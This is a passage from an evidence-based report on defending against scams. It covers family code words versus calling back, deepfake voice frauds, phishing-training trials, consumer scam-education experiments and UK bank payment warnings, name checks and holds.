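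Multiplying reported losses by 100 is probably too much. The largest correction in the FTC's method multiplies them by 50. The agency's highest estimate for fraud of all kinds against older adults in 2024 was $81.5 billion, 34 times the $2.4 billion reported, according to CyberGuy's *Why scammers are targeting grandparents harder than ever*. A Gallup survey suggests a much smaller correction. Gallup estimated that American adults lost $68 billion to scams in 2025, according to Arshad (2026) in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. That is a little over three times the FBI's total for that year, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same crimes. Gallup also found that older people were no more likely than younger ones to fall victim to scams in general, so assuming that all the losses fall on families with older relatives is generous.

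If true losses are ten times those reported, four minutes a year is too much even for families with older relatives. A quicker version might be worthwhile. Starling's security chief said that agreeing on a phrase takes "a few minutes". If a family spends three minutes on this once, with no reminders, that averages 36 seconds a year over five years. For families with older relatives, the word would then have to prevent about a quarter of the losses to justify the time if it is valued at the lower wage, or two-thirds at the higher one. But a family that never practises its word is more likely to forget it.

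These calculations leave out the terror of believing that a child is in danger, which may matter more than the money. They also count the whole ten-minute conversation as time spent on the code word, though the same conversation could cover calling back, which protects against much larger frauds. The code word might then add only a minute or two.

### What calling back costs

Calling back needs almost no preparation and takes time only when somebody asks for something. If time is valued at $14.50 an hour, a two-minute call costs 48 cents. The call is worth making before sending $5,400 if the chance of fraud is more than about 1 in 11,000, assuming the call would expose it.

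Someone who makes two unnecessary calls a year spends four minutes on them, the same as on the code word. But calling back also works against fake technical support and fake officials, and reported losses from those two frauds justify up to 45 minutes a year. At the lower wage, calling back would break even if it prevented about 9% of those losses.

The number for calling back has to come from somewhere other than the caller, such as the back of a bank card. In Britain, people can dial 159 to reach their bank, which saves them from looking up a number while frightened. Westpac tells customers that a real organisation "will not be offended" if they hang up and call back. That probably matters, since some people would find it rude to hang up on their bank.

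### Frauds that a family word can't reach

In the best-known deepfake fraud, scammers posed as colleagues of an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup. He received a message from someone claiming to be the company's chief financial officer in London. According to The Standard, the message invited him to an encrypted video meeting with four to six other staff. The "CFO" spent most of the meeting telling him to send money to different accounts, then ended it in a hurry. By the time police received a report on January 29, 2024, he had sent about HK$200 million (US$26 million) in 15 transfers, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

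The employee had at first suspected phishing, but the people in the meeting looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. In effect, he checked the message by joining a call that the scammers controlled. A family code word would have been irrelevant, but calling the real finance chief on a number from the company directory would probably have ended the fraud before the first transfer. The transfers averaged US$1.7 million each, and two minutes of an employee's time cost $1.23 at $37 an hour, so such a call would be worth making even if only one transfer in 1.4 million were fraudulent. Companies can require these calls only from the few employees who move large sums.

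The 2026 voice-note case is a fairer test of a family word, because the scammers did pose as a relative. Wen Wei Po's *騎劫WhatsApp帳戶騙案｜男子遭假父親呃千萬元存款* (2026) reports that they took over the WhatsApp account of a Hong Kong man's father and sent the son voice messages that closely resembled the father's voice and way of speaking. They first asked for HK$1 million, supposedly for a friend, and then for HK$2 million more. The son kept paying into different accounts until he told them his savings were gone. He lost more than HK$10 million (US$1.27 million) and learned of the fraud only when police contacted him.

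A code word could have stopped this scam if the son had asked for it, but he suspected nothing, and a request to help a friend isn't the kind of emergency most code-word advice describes. The word would also have been useless if the family had ever typed it in that chat, where the scammers might have read it. This case supports Starling's advice to share the phrase in person and never store it digitally.

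A phone call would have worked, but only outside WhatsApp, since the scammers controlled the father's account. WeLiveSecurity's suggestion to message a relative through an existing group would be risky here because a scammer could answer from that account.

The headline of TechRadar's *WhatsApp scam costs Hong Kong man $1.27 million* presented secret codewords as the best protection. The Hong Kong police instead told people to phone the person who seems to be asking for money, turn on two-factor authentication and log out unfamiliar devices. The police said only that scammers may use AI to imitate voices, so it isn't certain that these scammers did, but calling back works either way.

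The table compares these two cases with three others.

| Fraud | Loss | Family code word | Calling a known number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup employee, fake finance chief on video | HK$200 million | Doesn't apply | Would probably have worked |
| Merchant, cloned voice of a supplier's financial manager | HK$145 million | Doesn't apply | Would probably have worked if he had a genuine number |
| Financial manager, supervisor's hijacked account | HK$12.2 million | Doesn't apply | Would probably have worked by phone |
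| Son, voice notes from his father's hijacked account | Over HK$10 million | Might have worked if he had asked | Would probably have worked by phone |
| Mother in California, fake kidnapping | US$5,400 | Might have worked if the caller had let her ask | Worked, but five hours late |

Lo reports the merchant's case in *Hongkongers lose HK$200 million to scams in a week, AI voice-cloning used*, and The Standard reports the financial manager's. These cases show that code words don't cover some of the most expensive impersonations. They can't show how often each check would help, because newspapers prefer to report large losses and companies can lose far more than families.

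### When the check fails

The mother in California, Deborah Del Mastro, had little opportunity to use a code word. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter, and played a few seconds of what sounded like her daughter crying. He ordered her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her. For five hours she followed his instructions and wired money to Mexico. When she didn't find her daughter at the grocery store where the scammers had promised to release her, Del Mastro called her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

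WeLiveSecurity says scammers use cloned voices for only a few seconds at a time and mix them with sobbing. The family then has nobody to ask for the code word, and the supposed kidnapper can refuse to put the relative back on the phone. A scammer posing as the relative can claim to be concussed, or too frightened to remember the word. Families can agree in advance that if the caller doesn't give the word, whatever the excuse, nobody pays until they have reached the relative another way. Even then, a code word may not be much help to the 8% of people in Starling's survey who said they would send whatever the caller needed even if the call seemed strange.

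Real relatives sometimes forget the code word. According to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), the answer to a question about a shared memory is harder for a scammer to steal than a fixed, written-down password, but it is also harder to recall quickly under stress. For example, a child in real trouble might go blank when a parent asks who taught them in third grade.

A caller's failure to give the code word is weaker evidence of a scam than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all urgent calls for money are fake, that 80% of real relatives remember the word under stress, and that 1% of scammers have learned it. A caller who gives the word is genuine about 99% of the time, but one in six callers who can't give it is a real relative in trouble. Because it would be a mistake to hang up on that relative and do nothing, Starling, WeLiveSecurity and AARP all tell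 people to contact the relative another way if the caller doesn't give the word.

So the code word is more useful for confirming a real relative than for exposing an impostor. It helps most when a relative has lost their phone and is calling from a stranger's, because calling their usual number won't reach them.

People can also give the word away. The head of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, told CBS News that some victims had said the word before the caller did. The person asking for money should always have to say it first.

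In November 2026 a blogger proposed replacing the family code word with a six-digit code that an authenticator app on each relative's phone changes every 30 seconds. The person answering asks for the first three digits, and the caller asks for the last three. A stolen code soon expires, and a scammer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing three digits. But everyone has to install the app, scan the same QR code and find the number during a crisis, and anyone holding an unlocked family phone can read out the code. For most families, this would add more friction than even the benefit of an ordinary code word could justify.

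Some of LaRubbio and colleagues' participants pointed out that calling back fails when the relative doesn't answer. Scammers may plan for this by calling while the relative is abroad. One participant would ask the caller who else in the family knew about the emergency, and then phone that person. Calling another relative takes no preparation. If the caller says that a grandson is in a police cell or a hospital, the family can also look up the number of the police station or hospital and call it.

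## Teaching people to recognise scams

Calling back only protects people who think of doing it. Employers, banks and governments try to give people the idea in advance, through online courses, leaflets and short videos about how scams work. The best evidence on whether this changes behaviour comes from workplaces, because an employer can send its own staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks.

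### Ten fake emails in San Diego

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Over eight months of 2023, the centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails. Employees failed the test if they clicked the link.

Every employee also had to take an online security course once a year, with videos and quizzes, much of it about phishing. People finished the course at different times of year, so the researchers could check whether those who had taken it recently clicked less. They found no significant link. If anything, the odds of clicking fell by 0.2% for each month since the course. The course dates were not random, and there was no group that had never taken it, so a small benefit lasting for years is possible, though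 not very likely, since earlier researchers found that what people learn from such courses fades within months.

The trial also tested embedded training, a lesson that appears when someone clicks a link in a fake phishing email. The medical centre randomly assigned a fifth of employees to see only an error page. The others saw one of four lessons. Each lesson was either general or about the email they had just clicked, and either plain text or a series of questions. The table shows how many people clicked on six of the ten emails. The last column averages the four groups that received lessons.

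| Subject of the fake email | No lesson | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

Across all ten emails, the average click rate was 13.8% without lessons and 12.0% with them, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. UC San Diego's press release, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, describes this as a 2% lower likelihood of clicking. That understates the effect, because the lessons prevented about two clicks per hundred emails, or roughly one in eight of the clicks that would otherwise have happened. The true benefit may be slightly larger, because some people who saw the error page probably guessed what had happened.

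The choice of email affected the click rate far more than the training did. 1.8% of recipients clicked on the Outlook email, and 30.8% clicked on the one about vacation policy. An employer that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December, with no untrained group for comparison, would credit its training for the drop in clicks. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

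### Ten seconds of training

Most employees barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, over three-quarters lasted less than a minute, and only 24% were completed. Employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so they don't seem to have grown tired of the lessons. Also, only those who clicked saw a lesson, which in a typical campaign was about a tenth of the staff.

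Interactive lessons looked more promising. Among employees assigned to them, those who had completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who had not. Ho and colleagues note that people who answer every question may be more careful and would have clicked less anyway. But they also point out that if carefulness were the whole explanation, people who completed a plain-text lesson should have clicked less too, and they did not.

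That argument is reasonable but not decisive. Completing a plain-text lesson took only one press of a button, so the people who did it may differ from those who completed an interactive lesson. The medical centre assigned people to the two kinds of lesson at random, and the groups had almost the same average click rates, 12.0% for interactive lessons and 12.1% for plain text. But so few people finished the interactive lessons that this result fits either explanation.

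### A company where training backfired

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, had already reported a less encouraging result. They worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT, which sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. For half of the employees, falling for one led to a training page that explained what they had missed and offered a video and quizzes, all optional.

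The group with training did worse, clicking 3,593 times compared with 3,087 in the other group, or about 6.1% of emails against 5.2%. They also took more dangerous actions, such as entering a password (2,730 against 2,155). The page may have reassured people too much. Of the questionnaire respondents who remembered it, 43% said it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

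San Diego's plain-text lessons were similar and did slightly more good than harm, so the training may have backfired because of something particular to that company or that page. Together, the two trials suggest that such a page leads to anything from one extra click to two fewer clicks per hundred emails. In a smaller experiment in 2024, Lain and others found that training helped a little, but no more than emails that only warned staff of consequences if they failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

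The company also put a warning banner on some employees' fake phishing emails. Employees with no banner clicked 3,964 times, those with a short banner 1,427 times, and those with a detailed one 1,289 times. The banners cut clicks by about two-thirds, while San Diego's lessons cut them by an average of about one-eighth. But the company put banners only on the fake phishing emails, so employees could learn that any email with a banner was phishing. An ordinary filter would also flag some genuine emails, and people would probably heed its warnings less.

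### Lessons for the public

Outside the workplace, researchers mostly test lessons with quizzes. In *Can you spot a scam?* (2023), Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues showed 1,000 people in Kenya 12 real text messages, eight of them scams, and asked them to identify the scams. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half spent about a minute on the usual tips, which warned about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for PINs.

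The tips raised the share of scams that people recognised by 8 percentage points, from 69%. They also lowered the share of genuine messages that people recognised, which was 71% without tips. The drop was 7 points among participants paid for correct answers and 9 points among the rest. For unpaid participants, the group averages imply that d′, which measures skill at telling scams from genuine messages, was 1.05 without tips and 1.04 with them, while *c*, the lean towards calling a message genuine, fell from 0.03 to −0.22. The tips made people more suspicious and more confident, but not more skilful.

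The tips reduced accuracy only on two of the four official messages, the two that had a feature the tips warned about. Banks and phone companies could fix much of this by no longer sending customers shortened links.

The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees American stockbrokers, helped run an experiment with a much longer follow-up. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) taught some of about 2,000 American adults about five sales tricks, including huge promised returns and false urgency, through either a three-minute video or a text version of the same material. Participants then rated their willingness to invest in fraudulent and genuine offers from 1 to 10. Three months later, the researchers assigned half of those who had received a lesson to get the other version as a reminder.

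| Group | Fraudulent, at once | Genuine, at once | Fraudulent, six months later | Genuine, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Both, three months apart | 3.0 or 3.2 | 4.5 or 4.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

At first, the lessons lowered interest in fraudulent offers by more than two points and in genuine ones by much less, so people had become more discerning as well as more cautious. After six months, over 90% of the effect on fraudulent offers had gone among people who hadn't received the reminder, while about a quarter of it remained among those who had. The small differences for genuine offers at six months could be due to chance. Even the group with the reminder was more willing to invest in the frauds than in the genuine offers at that point.

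In both experiments, some people gained nothing. The Kenyan tips helped people with more education and those who used more digital financial services. In the American experiment, the reminder had no measurable effect on the third of participants with the lowest scores on tests of reasoning and vocabulary. Members of that group who saw only the text became less likely to think the frauds would cost them money.

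A game produced the most encouraging quiz results. In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play a 15-minute mobile game about scammers' tricks, spend ten minutes on awareness videos and safety tips, or play an unrelated game. Participants then took a test with five scams and five genuine situations. ShieldUp! improved scam recognition by an amount the researchers call moderate, and the awareness material helped less. Both also made people more suspicious of genuine cashback rewards and discounts.

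After 21 days, the extra suspicion had faded in both groups, while ShieldUp! players were still better at recognising scams than before they played. If this result holds, the game improved skill and not just caution. But the researchers had designed the game themselves. They also retested only the two groups that had learned about scams, so some of the lasting gain could have come from practice with the test. The comparison slightly favoured the game, because some of the tips, such as changing passwords regularly and avoiding public networks for email, would hardly help anyone recognise a fake job offer. And 21 days is too short to show whether the effect of a game fades more slowly than that of a video.

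People can learn about fraud without being frightened away from useful services. In an experiment with very small businesses in Nigeria, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) found that well-timed lessons increased trust in digital finance as well as knowledge (*Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*).

### Why quiz gains shrink in real life

Like the deepfake tests, these quizzes contain a far higher share of fakes than daily life does. If one message in a hundred were a scam and the Kenyan tips worked as they did in the experiment, they would help people catch about one more scam per 1,000 messages but also lead them to reject 70 to 90 more genuine ones. The real number of extra rejections would be lower, since Kubilay and colleagues deliberately chose messages that were hard to judge, but a quiz in which two-thirds of the messages are scams has too few genuine messages to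 show most of these mistakes.

People taking a quiz also expect scams, but a nurse in San Diego opening an email about vacation policy probably didn't. Volunteers in an earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training, but many of the San Diego employees closed the training page at once. At home, nobody has to take a course. In the FINRA Foundation's survey of American consumers, *Confident you can detect financial fraud?* (2026), 63% said they would put money into an offer with several signs of fraud, and only 12% actively looked for information about fraud.

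Quizzes also leave out the pressure that scammers apply. *ImmuniFraug* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to add it to the lesson. A chatbot played the scammer, by voice and text, with some of 846 Chinese undergraduates, and kept pushing when a student hesitated. These students did better than those who had read official advice on a test of eight multiple-choice questions straight afterwards, but the test didn't put them under pressure.

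The last problem is that people forget what they learn. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which gains on security quizzes disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they disappeared after a month. The gains from lessons on spotting deepfakes also shrank within two weeks. If the benefit of a yearly lesson fell steadily to nothing over six months, the average protection over the year would be a quarter of what a test on the first day measured. A warning shown during a scam avoids this problem, though it has others.

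### The price of an hour's training

The San Diego figures allow a rough estimate of what training costs for each click it prevents. Suppose every employee spends an hour a year on training, that the hour is worth $37, and that it prevents 1.7 clicks per hundred phishing emails all year round. This is generous, because the 1.7 points came from the embedded lessons, and the yearly course had no measurable effect. If *n* real phishing emails reach each employee in a year, then

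cost per prevented click = $37 / (0.017 × n)

The last column of the table assumes that training takes only five minutes a year, about enough to open 12 fake emails and glance at the occasional lesson. Neither column includes licence fees or IT staff time.

| Real phishing emails per employee per year | Clicks prevented per 1,000 employees | Cost per click, one hour of training | Cost per click, five minutes |
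|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | $2,176 | $181 |
| 4 | 68 | $544 | $45 |
| 12 | 204 | $181 | $15 |

The first row may be the most realistic for an employer with good email filters. In five months, Lain and colleagues found 28,830 real phishing emails that resembled ones employees had reported. That is a little more than one per person per year across the company's whole workforce, though emails that nobody reported would raise the figure.

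Clicking on a fake email also doesn't always lead to a loss. At the same company, 73% of clicks led to a dangerous action, so preventing one such action would cost about $3,000 in staff time. If each action gave away a working password, and text-message codes stopped 96% of the thieves, as they did with bulk phishing in Google's study, training would cost about $74,000 for each hijacked account it prevented.

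A hospital could lose far more than that in a single serious attack, so the hour isn't necessarily wasted. But the hospital could probably get more protection by spending the money on tools that work even if the employee has forgotten the course. Ho and colleagues suggest physical security keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the genuine site.

The five-minute version is much easier to justify because it takes little time, although its benefit is small. It takes up more of people's time when employers respond to disappointing results by making the lessons longer, and in San Diego, people who had spent more time on the lessons were no less likely to click later.

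### Reporting and people at high risk

Training employees to report suspicious emails is more promising than training them never to click. An attacker may need only one click. If a typical San Diego email reached 50 people who clicked independently, the chance that at least one would click would be 99.9% without lessons and 99.8% with them. When employees report suspicious emails, having many recipients helps the employer, because one alert employee can protect everyone else.

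Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, 8 to 25 would report it, probably one of them within five minutes. Staff kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and those told they had been right reported more.

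The reports were right 68% of the time, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. False alarms did little harm because software sorted the reports first, leaving IT staff only about one and a half reports a day to check by hand. Neither trial tested whether lessons increase reporting, so the button and the feedback may matter more than any course. Families have no IT department, but a bank or phone company could use customers' reports in much the same way.

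Training also makes more sense for people at high risk. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an experiment with 895 people whom the US Postal Inspection Service had identified as fraud victims. Volunteers phoned them and either warned them about a type of fraud or asked about their television preferences. Two or four weeks later, the researchers tried a mock fraud on them. Warnings reduced susceptibility even when they were about a different fraud. A warning about the same fraud led more people to refuse outright, but its effect seemed to fade faster.

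This is better evidence than a quiz score because it measures how people responded to an actual approach weeks later. The time is also easier to justify. If past victims have ten times the average risk, the break-even time for AI-related investment scams rises from ten minutes a year to an hour and forty minutes, which is more than enough for a phone call and a reminder.

Targeted training doesn't guarantee success. At another American healthcare system, employees who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years had to take an intensive course, and they still clicked more often than their colleagues after it. There was no similar untrained group for comparison, so we can't rule out that they would have done even worse without the course.

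People at high risk are also hard to identify before they lose money. PLANADVISER's *FINRA Study Tests Senior Vulnerability to Social Security Scams* reports an experiment in which researchers posed as government officials and contacted 664 older adults. Of these, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, but their psychological and behavioural measures were much like the other participants'. Checking whether someone has been defrauded before may therefore be more practical than using a questionnaire, though it comes too late to prevent the first loss.

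## Bank warnings, delays and name checks before a payment

A bank can interrupt a scam before the first loss, because the money has to pass through it. In authorised payment fraud, the customer sends the money willingly, so login security doesn't help. UK consumers lost £460 million this way in 2023, according to *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a report by the consultancy Frontier Economics for the Payment Systems Regulator. UK bank transfers usually arrive within moments, and the money is hard to get back. In the first year of new refund rules, banks recovered 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund.

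A bank's mildest option is to show every customer the same general notice before every transfer. It can instead show a warning only when a payment looks unusual, and describe the scam it suspects. It can check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. It can hold the payment for hours or days while staff investigate, or refuse to send it. Each step generally adds more friction and does more harm when the bank is wrong. The receiving bank can also close accounts that criminals use to collect money, which honest senders never notice.

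### Eight versions of a banking app

Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested warnings in a mock banking app. They recruited 15,888 UK adults, of whom 8,958 finished. Each participant dealt with three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three, chosen at random, was fraudulent and contained signs of fraud.

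Participants had a reason to make the genuine payments as well as avoid the fraudulent one. Open Banking (2021), in what seems to be an earlier account of the experiment, reports that paying the tax bill earned participants half the value of the payment, while failing to pay it could cost them £5,000.

The researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary app, which already showed some warnings, or to one of seven versions with different combinations of three changes. Targeted warnings appeared mainly when a payment looked risky. Extra buttons let people cancel, save the payment for later or call the bank. Loss messages showed people how much money they could lose. The table shows the six versions whose results the researchers report most clearly.

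| Version of the app | Fraudulent payments made | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary app | 22% | 57% |
| Extra buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Extra buttons and loss messages | 8% | about 37% |
| Targeted warnings | no reliable change | 65% |
| Targeted warnings and loss messages | no reliable change | 67% |
| Targeted warnings and extra buttons | 4% | 50% |

The extra buttons alone more than halved fraudulent payments, but they also made people abandon many genuine ones. If refusing to pay counts as calling a request fake, the averages imply that d′, the ability to tell fraudulent requests from genuine ones, rose only from 0.95 to 1.11. The averages also imply that *c*, which measures bias towards paying or refusing, fell from −0.30 to −0.73, a large shift towards refusing both kinds of request.

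Combining the buttons with targeted warnings raised d′ to 1.75, but some of that improvement came from the app's accuracy. In one version, the targeted warnings were always right, and in the other, the app's only mistakes were flagging some genuine payments. Banks can't match that accuracy. One large UK payment firm told Frontier Economics that it detects 53% of the value of scam payments before they go out, so targeted warnings there could miss nearly half of the money at risk.

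Loss messages alone did less, cutting fraudulent payments from 22% to about 18%. They had no effect on the fake tax bill, perhaps because people feared the tax office more than losing money, and they made no reliable difference when the fraudulent request came third. The version with targeted warnings and buttons still worked on the third request, cutting fraudulent payments from 18% to 1%. That is encouraging, but the test covered only three payments in one sitting, so it is unclear whether people would still notice the buttons after a year.

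The researchers' briefing told participants that some requests might be fraudulent, and, as in the scam quizzes, no scammer was pressing them to pay. In the ordinary app, participants refused 43% of genuine payments, far more than real customers would, since people usually know why they are paying someone. Akesson and colleagues think their briefing made participants too suspicious, so they treat the harm to genuine payments as an upper limit.

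Older participants showed the same kind of suspicion. People aged 65 and over were 3 percentage points less likely than those aged 18 to 24 to pay a fraudster, but 23 points less likely to make genuine payments.

### How many genuine payments one prevented fraud costs

The best version of the app stopped 18 more frauds out of every 100 and lost 7 more genuine payments out of every 100. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the base rate. If *b* is the share of payments that are fraudulent among those where the bank intervenes, then

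genuine payments given up per fraud stopped = 0.07 × (1 − b) / (0.18 × b)

The last column of the table shows the average loss in a UK authorised payment fraud divided by that number. The average was around £950 in 2025, based on losses of about £460.9 million across roughly 480,000 scams. The result is the most loss or trouble that each abandoned genuine payment can cause before the intervention does more harm than good.

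| Share of payments that are fraudulent | Genuine payments given up per fraud stopped | Most that each can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.5 | £270 |
| 1 in 100 | 39 | £25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,900 | 24p |

The fraud rate in the last row is close to the base rate for all payments. Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that about one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, counting both authorised and unauthorised fraud. An intervention that deterred this many genuine payments would be indefensible if a bank used it on every transfer, but it would be reasonable if the bank could limit it to payments with a one-in-ten chance of fraud.

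Some abandoned payments would cost very little, because a customer who presses "save for later" may pay the next day. Others could cost far more than £270, for example if a customer hesitates over a deposit and loses the flat.

### The case for fewer warnings

The Payment Systems Regulator commissioned a review of the psychology of these scams, Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025). It argues for a "less is more" approach, in which banks remove warnings from low-risk payments and concentrate them on risky ones. This would limit habituation and avoid slowing legitimate payments.

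The review also questions whether the payment screen is the best place for a warning. By then, buyers may have committed to the purchase and want to finish paying. A message on the marketplace where the laptop is for sale could reach them while they are still deciding, but a bank doesn't control that page.

This literature review by Axiom Economics didn't evaluate the warnings that banks now use. Its main evidence about payment warnings is the experiment by Akesson and colleagues, which supports only part of the argument. Targeting the warnings did not by itself make people reliably better at avoiding fraud, but it raised the share of genuine payments that went through by 8 percentage points. That increase is reason enough to remove a warning that adds no protection. According to the review, nudges, which are small changes in how choices appear, have also often had weaker effects in practice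 than early studies suggested.

*Experimental evidence on Educational Tips and Warnings within a Digital Payment App* (Gulesci, 2024) describes a second experiment on the wording of warnings, registered by researchers at the Central Bank of Ireland and Trinity College Dublin. They planned to divide 3,000 people among an ordinary mock app, general fraud tips, tips about the particular scam, and a visual warning with very little text, and to count genuine and fraudulent payments separately. They expected to finish by May 2025 but don't appear to have published any results. The planned sample was large enough to detect a change of about 3.5 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss an effect slightly weaker than that of Akesson and colleagues' loss messages.

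Warnings may work better on software that shops for people. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, rebuilt 363 scam websites and 53 genuine ones, then sent AI agents to do ordinary tasks such as buying goods or booking a rental. Without a warning, agents running on six models completed the final step, usually a payment, on 11% to 35% of the scam sites. For three of the models, the researchers also added one sentence to the user's request: "some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details". Detection rose by 25 percentage points and the share of agents deceived fell by 24, while completion of genuine tasks fell by 3. If one site in 100 were a scam, an agent would abandon about 12 genuine tasks for each scam it avoided, about a third of the number for people using the best banking app in the UK experiment. The warning also takes nobody's attention once it is in the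 agent's instructions, though the user has to deal with any purchase the agent drops.

### Money that customers didn't send

Banks often measure their warnings by the payments customers abandon. National Australia Bank's press release *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments in November and December 2024 after seeing an alert. The alerts appear when a payment is out of character for the customer or raises other concerns about a scam.

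An abandoned payment isn't necessarily a prevented fraud. Some customers will have given up on genuine purchases, and some would have changed their minds without an alert. Others may have paid the same scammer later, from another bank or in smaller amounts. A victim who tried three times could also be counted three times. Abandoned payments peaked at A$26 million in December, but people also make more payments before Christmas.

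The UK experiment gives an idea of how misleading such a total can be. If one in ten flagged payments were fraudulent and customers behaved like the participants who used the best version of the app, they would abandon 546 of every 1,000 flagged payments. Of those, 450 would be genuine and 96 fraudulent, but people using the ordinary app would also have abandoned 78 of the fraudulent ones. The best version would therefore have stopped only 18 more frauds, about 3% of the abandoned payments. Real customers would surely abandon fewer genuine payments, so the true share is probably higher, but NAB gave neither the number of alerts nor any figures from which to estimate it.

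A randomised trial among customers with flagged payments would have to count confirmed fraud losses over several months, including losses at other banks. It would also have to count the genuine payments that customers delayed or never made. Few banks would be willing to leave suspected victims without a warning. Banks could instead compare two kinds of alert, or compare payments that scored just above the threshold for an alert with those just below it. Akesson and colleagues point out that a live trial might need many millions of payments because fraud is so rare.

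Some of the figures that UK payment firms gave Frontier Economics have similar weaknesses. One firm increased weekly alerts to its fraud investigators by 207% and reported that the value of fraud it prevented rose by 193%. Each alert therefore prevented slightly less fraud on average than before, so the gain seems to have come from checking more payments rather than choosing them better.

Another firm added an indicator to its app that shows whether the bank is phoning the customer at that moment. Reports of scammers posing as the bank fell by more than 70% after the firm introduced the indicator in 2024, along with new detection rules. There was no comparison group, and the firm can't separate the effect of the indicator from that of the rules. This is still better evidence than a count of abandoned payments because it measures reported scams. Customers can check the indicator in seconds,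 and it gives them the information they need when a call worries them.

### Checking the payee's name

The UK's name-checking service, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account and reports any mismatch before the money leaves. The largest banks began introducing it in 2020, when it covered around 90% of transfers. The regulator extended it to more firms in 2023 and 2024, and it now covers about 99% of transfers on Faster Payments, the main system for instant payments.

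The name check should work best against scammers who divert a payment meant for somebody else. If a fake invoice uses a builder's name but the scammer's account number, the names won't match. The check does little when the customer expects to pay a stranger. A man who pays "Daniel" for a laptop that doesn't exist will see a match if the account is in that name, and may feel reassured. Purchase scams like this made up 55% of UK authorised payment fraud cases in April 2023. Scammers can also explain away a mismatch, as they in effect did when they told the Hong Kong man to send money to his father's friend.

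There is no good estimate here of how much fraud name checks have prevented. Losses were still high in 2023, when most transfers already had a name check, but they might have been higher without the checks. Frontier Economics suspects much of the benefit came before its study began, and it didn't try to isolate the effect of the later expansion. Because smaller firms joined years after the large ones, researchers could compare diverted-payment fraud at both groups before and after each joined.

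Name checks need less evidence of benefit than most precautions to be worthwhile, because they happen automatically and a customer has to stop and think only if the names differ. Some mismatches are false alarms, for example when a plumber trades under a business name but uses a personal account. It would help to know what share of mismatches are false alarms.

### Holding a payment

Scammers often set a deadline, and a payment delay can last past it. During the delay, the customer may talk to a relative or hear from the real company, and bank staff have time to phone the customer. Since October 30, 2024, UK law has allowed payment firms to hold an outgoing payment for longer than before if they suspect fraud or dishonesty.

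The effect of that law is very hard to measure because it came into force only about three weeks after a rule that made firms refund victims. Firms also didn't give Frontier Economics comparable figures on how many payments they held, how many of those were genuine, or how long customers waited. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments at first but later stopped fewer genuine ones and dealt with them faster.

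The available evidence on the harm comes mostly from interviews. Businesses were a particular concern, because a held payment can leave staff without their wages or interrupt a property sale. A consumer organisation described the serious hardship a frozen account caused a woman with very limited mobility who relied on online banking. A company with an interest in payments made through another company's app reported that when one bank started requiring a card reader for customers' first such payment to a shop, the share who completed it fell by about 10 percentage points.

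However, the ombudsman received few complaints about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the year after the refund rule began. This suggests friction hasn't driven many people away from the service. But it is weak evidence of how much time they lost, because most people have no equally convenient way to pay and may put up with the delays.

Some firms go further and refuse certain payments. NAB blocks some transfers to high-risk cryptocurrency exchanges, and a UK firm that had resisted such "blunt restrictions" eventually limited cryptocurrency and international payments. Refusals avoid habituation, but they also block payments for genuine investments.

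### Making the bank pay

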